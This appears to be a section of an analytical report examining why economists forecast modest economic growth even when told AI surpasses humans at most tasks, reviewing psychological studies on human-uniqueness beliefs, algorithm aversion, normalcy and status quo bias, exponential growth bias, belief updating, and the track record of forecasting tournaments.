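In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin report five studies with 5,111 people. They divided human traits into those people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those people think it lacks, such as humour, beliefs and a personality. In the main test, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings than the other group to the traits AI seemed to lack, but didn't give lower ratings to the traits it seemed to share. In another of the five studies, just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

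People could keep believing that humans are special even as AI improves a great deal, if they respond by attaching more importance to whatever it still can't do. An economist told to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks might concentrate on the few that are left. But the traits people consider essential to being human may not be needed for production. Someone may think that humour and personal beliefs make us who we are and still expect machines to run every factory and laboratory.

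Workers show a similar reaction when they think about their careers. *Poets Over Quants* (2025), a paper covering nine studies with 2,320 people, finds that the prospect of automation makes people value creativity more. According to PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, participants tended to stress technical skills until the researchers prompted them to think about automation. In the last two studies, they kept stressing creativity even when the researchers told them that generative AI excels at creative tasks. If the human-uniqueness explanation is right, something similar happens in the FRI survey, where respondents read that AI has an ability and then answer as if it didn't. But job applicants have to stress some skill, and creativity may still be the best one they can offer.

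Other experiments suggest that AI can weaken the belief. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people see other humans as less human. The effect was weaker when the machines' abilities were unlike our own. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist pilyoung describes a study in which people who had encountered ChatGPT began to doubt that the human mind is unique in what it can do and feel. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. The effect they found may have been strongest when people mostly read about AI rather than using it.

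People express mild doubts about machines when researchers ask them directly. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) asked 286 people how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The average answer was 2.62 on a five-point scale, 0.29 standard deviations below the midpoint. The average answer for whether a computer could ever become conscious was 2.28, or 0.61 standard deviations below the midpoint.

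Doubts about machine consciousness could affect economic forecasts if people think some jobs require it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive, to work as a therapist or judge or to write complex books. There was no job or ability on the survey's list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. The median member of the public gave AI a 30% chance of having subjective experience by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. Anyone who accepts that 30% estimate and thinks AI needs subjective experience to work as a therapist should give it at most a 30% chance of matching human therapists by 2034.

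The public seems to believe in human uniqueness more than AI researchers do and, as that belief would predict, forecast less growth than AI experts in the FRI study's rapid scenario. But economists forecast less than either group. If belief in human uniqueness explains the difference, economists must hold it more strongly than the public, but Dreksler and colleagues didn't survey economists.

### Distrust of machines

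Many people prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Some of the best-known experiments on it in medicine are in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which attributes patients' resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about the individual patient. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

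Uniqueness neglect is a patient's worry that a machine will overlook what is different about their case, not a belief that humanity is unique. A machine that took a full history and adjusted the treatment could satisfy that patient. The result about other patients also makes this worry an unlikely cause of low forecasts, because an economist predicting the future of medicine is thinking mostly about other people's care.

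Patients will also accept a machine that does the job better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments. Participants had compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or AI, whose record was equal, slightly better or much better. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 5.3 when the AI's record was slightly better, and from 5.5 to 6.0 when it was much better. On average, then, people preferred a better AI to a worse human, though they favoured a better human even more strongly. Performance explained about 45% to 48% of the variation in answers after allowing for other factors, and the type of provider explained 13% to 22%.

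In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) denied ever claiming that people always reject AI. They said patients weigh a preference for human care against price and performance. By the end of this exchange, the two sides mostly disagreed about what the original paper had claimed.

The same trade-off appears outside medicine. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only if they think it more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. Coders, not the participants, judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how personal the task was, so the analysis is better evidence about which tasks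 attract distrust than about what participants believed. *From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang, combines 287 results from over 119,000 people and also includes capability among the characteristics of AI that matter for its acceptance.

Such distrust might slow the adoption of AI in therapy or teaching, but it is a poor reason to expect slow growth across the whole economy, because buyers of steel, electricity or software rarely need personal treatment from the producers.

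### What people will pay for a person

Expecting people to go on wanting human service isn't necessarily a bias. An economist who expects musicians to keep working may be predicting demand correctly.

Art provides the clearest experimental support. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* found that participants liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when its label said that AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, so belief in human uniqueness predicted how people valued a product. Because the works were identical, better AI couldn't close the gap as long as buyers knew which works AI had made. However, liking AI-labeled art less doesn't show that people would pay more for human-made art.

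Longoni and colleagues measured willingness to pay and found that participants would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human provider than to switch the other way. In another experiment, people chose among providers that differed in type, price ($20 to $60) and accuracy (81% to 87%). Longoni and colleagues calculate that the type of provider mattered most, accuracy slightly less and price much less. This suggests that many patients would pay tens of dollars more to see a person of equal accuracy, at least in a hypothetical choice. But a few percentage points of accuracy mattered almost as much to them as having a human provider, so most of them would probably choose a machine that was far more accurate.

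Some customers would rather avoid people. Longoni and colleagues expect that many patients may prefer an algorithm when their condition carries a stigma, as sexually transmitted diseases do. Customers who do want a person involved may need little of that person's time. Patients accepted AI when a human made the final decision, and a doctor who only had to approve a machine's recommendations could treat many more patients than doctors do today.

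These experiments make it reasonable to expect some human jobs to survive very capable AI. But for growth to stay as low as 3.5% while automated production booms, people would have to spend most of their money on human services, and the experiments don't show a preference nearly that strong.

### Other people's jobs

In July 2017, the news site Quartz surveyed 1,600 of its readers from 84 countries. Route Fifty (2017) reported that 90% expected automation to eliminate up to half of all jobs within five years, while 91% saw no risk to their own. The readers chose to take part, so they don't represent workers in general, and "up to half" could mean anything from a few jobs to half of them.

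Self-flattery fits these answers better than a belief in human uniqueness, because someone who thinks people are irreplaceable should expect other people's jobs to survive too. People often rate themselves above average and think misfortune is more likely to happen to others, so they may expect their own talents to escape automation without thinking that humans in general are special. They also know the difficulties of their own work in detail and see other jobs only from outside. AI researchers may have made the same mistake when they named computing and mathematics among the last occupations to become automatable. Alternatively, some of the Quartz readers may have had safer jobs than most people.

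A survey could separate self-flattery from knowledge of the job by asking people whether their own job is safer from automation than that of a colleague who does the same work. People who were flattering themselves would say theirs was safer, while people who were drawing on knowledge of the job would say both were equally safe. Neither would explain low growth forecasts, because an economist who expected machines to do everyone's work except economists' should still forecast rapid growth.

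Other surveys find less confidence. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* analyses a 2017 Eurobarometer poll that asked whether a robot or AI could do at least part of the respondent's job. The share who said yes ranged from 31% in Malta to 62% in Bulgaria. More recently, the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries found people sharply divided over how generative AI will affect their job security. The same research suggests that thinking about AI decisions makes people more critical of human decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to defend human superiority.

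People may also ignore what researchers tell them about AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Americans read that experts expected machines would be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Participants read that this would happen in 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group that read no date. They then estimated when AI would affect their own and other people's jobs. Those who had read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who had read that it was decades away. They may have thought the experts were wrong about the technology, or believed them and still expected working life to continue as before. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it adds to the doubt about whether FRI respondents really assumed the rapid scenario.

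### Which jobs economists expect to last

The FRI study is the only direct evidence here about economists. Karger and colleagues asked what share of the labour force would work in care and service jobs. These jobs already make up 46.3% of the labour force, so the category must include far more than nursing and childcare. The median economist expects the share to reach 52.5% by 2050 unconditionally and 57.1% in the rapid scenario.

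The slow scenario helps show how much of this increase depends on AI. The last two rows of the table combine economists' median forecasts for care work and labour force participation, so they are only approximate.

| | 2025 | 2050, slow scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and service work, share of labour force | 46.3% | 52.2% | 57.1% |
| Labour force, share of adults | 62.6% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
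| Care and service work, share of adults | 29.0% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Rest of labour force, including the unemployed, share of adults | 33.6% | 28.3% | 23.6% |

More than half of the increase from 46.3% to 57.1% occurs even in the slow scenario. An ageing population and higher incomes could explain that part without any belief about AI. The rest comes almost entirely from a decline in other work. Economists expect care and service work to be about the same size under rapid progress as in the slow scenario, and all other work to be about a sixth smaller.

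Ageing can't explain why AI would spare care work, since the population ages in both scenarios. Higher incomes would increase the demand for care, but this would create jobs for people only if machines couldn't provide the care or customers didn't want them to. In the rapid scenario, robots can assist in any home in the world, so a natural explanation is that economists believe people will want human carers. They may instead have assumed that robots would spread slowly, or that people who lost office jobs would take whatever work remained.

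Only 63 economists answered, so these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 60% for the 57.1% figure and 50% to 54% for the slow scenario. The intervals overlap, but the same economists answered both questions, so the difference between the scenarios is more reliable than the overlap suggests.

Other groups don't expect the same increase. In the rapid scenario, superforecasters expect care and service work to make up 52.0% of the labour force in 2050, AI experts expect 49.8%, and the public expects 42.0%, less than today's share. Economists expect the most care work and the least growth. A belief in the human touch could explain both forecasts, but so could an expectation that robots will spread slowly, and a comparison of four groups can't show which explanation is right.

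An expectation that current trends will continue fits the study's forecasts for particular occupations at least as well as a belief in human uniqueness does. Each respondent saw 10 of 43 occupational groups, ranked them by how much employment would change between 2025 and 2030, and marked which would grow. Economists were most optimistic about personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the military. They were most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The ranking didn't change significantly under the assumption of rapid AI progress.

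Human contact can't fully explain this order. In the study's combined ranking, teachers were only just above the line for no change in employment, below cleaners and engineers, and sales workers were below that line. Low birth rates may reduce demand for schoolteachers, but a forecaster who thought mainly about where people want to deal with people would probably have ranked both teachers and sales workers higher.

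Economists also did not rank jobs by how much today's AI can help with them. Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts with a measure of exposure, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time, and found a correlation close to zero. A forecaster who expected language models to destroy the jobs they can help with would have produced a negative correlation. Economists ranked assemblers and machine operators, whose work is mostly physical, near the bottom alongside clerks, whose work is mostly text. Factory and clerical jobs have been declining for a long time, so someone extending past trends would have given much the same ranking.

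But exposure is a poor measure of which jobs will disappear. AI that makes workers faster can increase demand for what they produce, and employment also depends on trade, ageing and public spending. The forecasts end at the start of 2030, almost a year before the scenario's AI has to exist. Because each economist saw fewer than a quarter of the occupations, an average of only about 16 economists judged each one. If half of 16 people expect an occupation to grow, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, which could hide a modest relationship with exposure or a real difference between the scenarios.

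### The missing link

We know of no study that measures both belief in human uniqueness and forecasts of AI's economic effects in the same people, so we can't tell whether people who think humans are special also tend to expect little growth from AI.

Giger (2024) describes a suitable measure of this belief, the Belief in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale, a questionnaire originally about social robots. In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI and gave it to 296 Polish students. Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness had more negative attitudes to AI as a coworker. However, the researchers didn't ask for forecasts, and someone can dislike the idea of an AI colleague but still expect AI to transform the economy.

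Other surveys come close. Dreksler and colleagues asked the same people which jobs require subjective experience and when AI might have it, but not about growth or employment. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in 20 countries judged whether AI could reproduce traits such as warmth, fairness and imagination in six occupations. They also said how much they feared AI in those jobs, which isn't a forecast. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes questions on whether AI will match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether talking to AI could ever adequately replace human interaction. Comparing each person's answers would show whether the two beliefs are correlated, though neither question is about the economy.

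Researchers could fill the gap by adding Giger's scale to a survey like the FRI study. If belief in human uniqueness lowers forecasts, economists who score high on the scale should raise their growth forecasts less than low scorers when told to assume the rapid scenario. Researchers could also use Santoro and Monin's method and have half the economists read about recent advances in AI before forecasting. If the reading made them value distinctively human traits more but left their growth forecasts unchanged, the belief would probably contribute little to the low forecasts.

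## Psychological evidence for expecting life to continue as normal

Psychologists have found that people underestimate compound growth, revise their beliefs too little after new evidence, and expect to change less in future than they have in the past. People who think economists underestimate AI often accuse them instead of status quo bias or normalcy bias, but psychologists use those terms for findings about how people make choices and react to danger, which have little to do with predictions.

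### Slow reactions to danger

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat signs of danger as ordinary and so respond late. Some of the best data come from the 2001 World Trade Center attacks. Investigators from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) telephoned 803 randomly chosen survivors, about 400 from each tower. In the first tower hit, the median time survivors took to start leaving was three minutes overall and five minutes on the floors just below the impact.

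Many people used this time to find out what was happening. *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) found longer delays among survivors who looked for more information and among those who thought the situation was more serious. If people had delayed because they thought everything was normal, those who saw more danger should have left sooner. In the second tower, over 90% of survivors had started to leave before the second plane hit, although an announcement had told people to return to their offices. But the interviews left out everyone who died, including any who stayed too long because they saw no danger.

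In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) conclude that people rarely act on a first warning and usually check it with friends, the news or the authorities. People can also overreact. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to.

Other studies find that many people stay put when they may be in danger. According to *Can nudges save lives*, 57.2% of residents of Hiroshima Prefecture had checked their shelters and evacuation routes by 2018, but only 0.74% of people evacuated during that year's heavy rains. In a laboratory game described in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, 152 people had 75 seconds to decide whether to flee a possible disaster. Leaving had the higher expected payoff if the disaster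 had a 50% chance of happening, but 57% stayed.

None of this is strong evidence about economists who spend eight hours on a survey at their desks. A study of aftershock warnings after California's Loma Prieta earthquake, described in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, may be more relevant. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too. Economists have seen many warnings that machines would cause mass unemployment come to nothing, so they could discount warnings about AI in the same way and forecast ordinary growth. However, earlier false alarms are evidence against a new warning, provided it resembles them.

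### Preferring the current state of affairs

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people hypothetical decisions, such as which investments to hold. Some saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same list with one option described as what they already had. People chose an option more often when it was described as the existing one. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these decisions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found the effect when people divided a budget, chose investments or chose a job, but not when they chose the colour of a car.

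Wanting things to stay the same is different from expecting them to. An economist could prefer today's economy and still expect AI to transform it. Two common explanations of status quo bias are that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and that they regret bad results more when they come from acting than from doing nothing. Neither applies to someone forecasting a growth rate, who gives up nothing by writing 10% instead of 3%. A third explanation is anchoring, which could apply here because forecasters in the FRI survey were shown past growth rates.

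If people other than the forecasters have a status quo bias, the low forecasts are more likely to be right. Xiao and colleagues mention a study of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, 75% of drivers kept their full right to sue when they could have given it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the same right, only 20% bought it. If patients, managers and regulators stick to existing arrangements in the same way, they will be slow to adopt AI, and an economist who predicts this is correctly accounting for their bias.

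### Underestimating compound growth

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). That is, people tend to expect a quantity that grows by a constant percentage to grow by a constant amount.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured the effect by asking people to continue growing series. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a simple model fitted the answers. People continued a series that multiplies by e^b at each step as though it multiplied by about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. They would therefore typically continue a series that doubles at each step as though it grew by less than 15% a step.

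With β at 0.2, people would extend a series growing 18% a year as if it were growing 3.4%, which is almost exactly what the FRI economists forecast for the rapid scenario. The match is probably a coincidence, because the experiment asked people to extend a series, while the FRI survey asked for a growth rate. An economist who imagined the economy of 2050 and worked backwards linearly would overestimate the growth rate. If output grew tenfold in 20 years, the correct rate would be 12% a year, but dividing the 900% increase by 20 gives 45%.

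The bias could still lower a forecast by distorting the forecaster's expectations of AI. Suppose the number of working robots doubles every two years after 2030. A forecaster who underestimates compound growth will expect far too few robots in 2045, and therefore too little output. Peter McCluskey's forecast of 32% growth relied on this kind of reasoning about how fast factories could build robots, so the bias could explain part of his disagreement with other forecasters.

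Later studies confirm the bias and show how to reduce it:

- In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.
- Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the participants who had to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but they made the same mistake. They did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time.
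- Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people's estimates were much more accurate when a graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line.
- According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people also do much better with shrinking series.

Economists work with growth rates and logarithmic graphs all the time, which should protect them somewhat from the bias, although it also occurs in people with advanced mathematical training. If the bias were the main cause of low forecasts, economists should have forecast more growth than the public, but in the rapid scenario they forecast less.

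### Revising too little

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards described a tendency he called conservatism, in which people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by much less than the evidence warrants. In one example, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The chance that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, because the draw is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, times as likely from that bag. Edwards's typical subject said 70% to 80%.

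This could easily produce a low conditional forecast. An economist would start from about 2.5%, learn that AI surpasses people at most tasks, and raise the forecast by only one point even though the evidence justified a larger increase.

But people don't always revise too little. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later asked people about a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, but the most common answer was 80%, as though the share of blue taxis didn't matter. A detailed description of superhuman AI could have the same effect as the witness and lead people to ignore past growth rates. We therefore can't tell from laboratory studies alone which mistake economists would make.

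People tend to underestimate how much they will change, a bias called the end-of-history illusion. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed more in the past decade than people ten years younger expected to change in the next decade. In one test, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

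Some of this may not be an illusion. If people expect their tastes to change but don't know in which direction, their best prediction is still their present tastes. An economist could similarly believe that the upheavals of industrialisation and computing are over, but the experiments concerned people's own personalities and preferences, and don't show that the illusion extends to a whole economy.

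### The case for starting from the past

People can find a plausible reason for almost any outcome, so forecasters protect themselves from persuasive stories by starting from how often similar things have happened before and adjusting only where the current case is clearly different.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how much expert judgement adds to past data. In spring 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, and racial bias. They forecast as many of the measures as they liked for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The organisers compared these forecasts with those from three simple methods: assuming the historical average, adding random steps like those in the past data, and extending a straight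 line.

The teams beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams made forecasts for the next six months and beat all three on five measures. In the first tournament, the teams were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public. Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. More confident teams were no more accurate.

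An economist who distrusts growth theory and keeps a forecast near 2.5% could reasonably cite these results. However, the first tournament began just as the pandemic was changing people's lives. The teams started their forecasts close to the last figures they had seen and, on many measures, predicted too little change. Expecting normal life worked less well in the first six months, when errors were larger, than in the last six, when many measures had begun to return to their old levels.

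AI that surpasses people at most tasks wouldn't fade as a pandemic does, so growth may not return to its old level. The tournaments also lasted a year at most, while the FRI survey covered growth more than 20 years away. The tournament results support starting from past data, but they don't show which past data an economist should use.

### Which past to start from

This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and each can give a different starting estimate.

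US income per person has grown steadily at 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue as before. Growth made no lasting jump in any of the six 25-year periods in that time. A rule due to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one to the number of occurrences, adding two to the number of trials, and dividing the first by the second. That gives (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or a 12.5% chance of a jump in the next 25 years. But if we count 20 rich countries separately, we have 120 periods without a jump to explosive growth, and the chance falls to 1/122, or 0.8%. The second figure is too low if these countries share the same technology and would all jump together.

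A jump in growth looks more likely when we consider a much longer history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of "growth modes" to estimates of world output over the last two million years. The table shows his preferred model, with doubling times converted to annual growth rates.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Annual growth | Doublings of output in this mode |
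|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | More than 9.2 so far |

Each new mode grew more than 100 times as fast as the last. If the next one did the same, the world economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson admits this seems fantastic, but argues that an accurate prediction of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes only that the history "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

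When we use past transitions to predict the next mode of economic growth, the answer depends heavily on how we measure time. Two transitions in two million years imply a chance of about 1 in 40,000 for any 25-year period. If we count doublings of output instead of years, the industrial mode has already lasted longer than either earlier mode, and the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also counts only the doublings of each mode's own contribution, which puts the next mode in 2067 or 2075.

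There is also reason for caution because the pattern rests on two transitions, and Hanson's figures for most of prehistory come from a handful of population estimates. His preferred model puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020. His formula gives growth at that point as the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, but the world economy has been growing at about 3%. Hanson's figures include population growth, so we can't compare them directly with the 2% for income per person.

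According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the long-run record could reflect continuous acceleration just as well as separate growth modes. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900 but rose greatly over the whole of history. It argues that people who don't trust any detailed explanation of this pattern should give explosive growth some probability.

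Today's economy belongs to all of these classes, so the data can't show which one to use. A forecaster has to decide whether AI resembles whatever caused the earlier jumps, and Hanson's account leaves this open. He observes that some parts of the economy always grow much faster than the whole, and that almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them raises overall growth to its own speed. Forecasters have good reason to put AI in that rare group if they think a shortage of human labour is the main limit on growth, but not if they think electricity and computers looked equally promising.

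McCluskey writes on Bayesian Investor that his forecast for the late 2040s should have been even higher than his 32% average for 2030 to 2050, because he uses Hanson's model and finds rising growth more plausible than falling growth. He thinks all the forecasters are extrapolating trends but disagree about what to do when the trends conflict.

### How strong the prior must be

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly someone must expect normal growth to forecast about 3.5% even after accepting that rapid AI progress has happened. Suppose the late 2040s will bring either a boom, with growth of 18%, or ordinary growth, which follows a bell curve centred on 3% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Suppose also that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 in 80% of the futures that lead to a boom and 10% of those that don't.

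Such AI is then eight times as likely in a future with a boom, so learning that it has arrived multiplies the odds of a boom by eight:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (0.80 / 0.10)

| Chance of a boom beforehand | Chance once rapid AI is granted | Median growth forecast | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 12.5% | 53% | 18% | 18% |

The first row is close to the median economist's answers for the rapid scenario, which were 3.5% and 7.0%. To give those answers in this example, an economist would have to start with only about a 1% chance of a boom. The 0.8% we got by counting 20 countries separately would be low enough, but the 12.5% from American history alone would put the median forecast at 18%.

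Conservatism could explain the economists' median forecast but not their 90th percentile. Edwards's typical subjects revised their estimates as if the evidence had only a quarter to two-fifths of its true strength on a logarithmic scale. Someone who started with a 12.5% chance of a boom and revised that little would end up at 19% to 25%. That person's median forecast would be between 3.6% and 3.9%, but their 90th percentile would still be 18%, because the chance of a boom would be well above 10%.

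The evidence may also be weaker than this example assumes, because the AI that causes a boom in the 2040s might not arrive until the 2030s. If only 20% of the futures with a boom had such AI by 2030, its arrival would just double the odds, and an economist could start with a 4% chance of a boom and still give the low answers. Someone who believes that people are irreplaceable would also treat rapid AI progress as weak evidence of a boom. A belief in human uniqueness, which reduces the weight of the evidence, can therefore lead to the same forecast as a normal-life prior, which lowers the starting probability.

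### Whether forecasters expect little change from other causes

Unlike a belief in human uniqueness, an expectation that normal life will continue should also lead people to predict little change from pandemics, wars and other causes unrelated to AI. The best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists in each risk estimated the chance that various causes would lead to human extinction by 2100.

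| Cause of extinction | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters put the risk from AI at about an eighth of the specialists' estimate. Their estimate for nuclear war was lower by about the same ratio, and their estimate for engineered pathogens by a much larger one. A general expectation that the world will go on as before explains all three low estimates, whereas doubts about whether machines can replace people could explain only the one for AI.

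However, specialists may choose their field because they are already worried about the risks they study, which would make other people look complacent by comparison. Estimates of such small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. And someone can expect humanity to survive without expecting growth to stay near its recent rate. They could believe, for example, that a war would leave survivors but halve the economy.

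The pandemic tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organisers asked about ordinary social measures and could check the answers. Social scientists underestimated how much several of those measures would change, and the cause had nothing to do with AI. But those forecasters weren't the FRI economists, and a shock only weeks old would have been hard for anyone to judge.

The evidence about the economists themselves is only suggestive. Their unconditional forecasts had to allow for war, disease and climate change as well as AI. Yet the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the late 2040s were 0.4% and 5.0%, which is roughly the range of five-year averages in the United States since 1950. A range this narrow fits a general expectation that life will continue as normal. But it is also compatible with taking disasters seriously, since the outcome of a catastrophe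 with a 5% chance could fall outside the range.

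## How past forecasts have fared and been revised

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk, also included questions about the next few years. It lasted four months and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had an outcome by mid-2025.

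### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

Some of these questions asked how well AI would do on the tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Forecasters also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that the groups had given to the actual outcomes.

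| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four errors count less against the forecasters than four unrelated ones would, because anyone who didn't foresee the rapid improvement of language models was likely to be wrong on every row of the table. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

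By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

Someone who expects the world to stay much as it is should have guessed low on both AI and climate technology, so the climate errors are evidence against that expectation as the cause of the AI errors. A belief in human uniqueness fits better, especially because superforecasters gave their lowest probability to the olympiad, the result that looks most like human brilliance. Another possible explanation is that forecasters started from high numbers for hydrogen and carbon capture because governments and companies had announced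 ambitious targets for them, while AI had no comparable targets. Both errors also fit the view that software will improve quickly while anything that needs factories and pipelines will disappoint, and many of the FRI economists seem to hold roughly that view.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. National growth also usually changes slowly, so these results give some support to an economist who extends the trend to 2029. But forecasts can miss when a quantity starts to change quickly, as the AI questions show.

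Superforecasters did worse on AI but were no less accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. If it is also unrelated to their views on growth, the tournament's results can't help us choose between Peter McCluskey's 32% and the other superforecasters' 4%. Some of its questions for 2030 may be more useful, since they cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services.

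### Forecasts that AI has nearly overtaken

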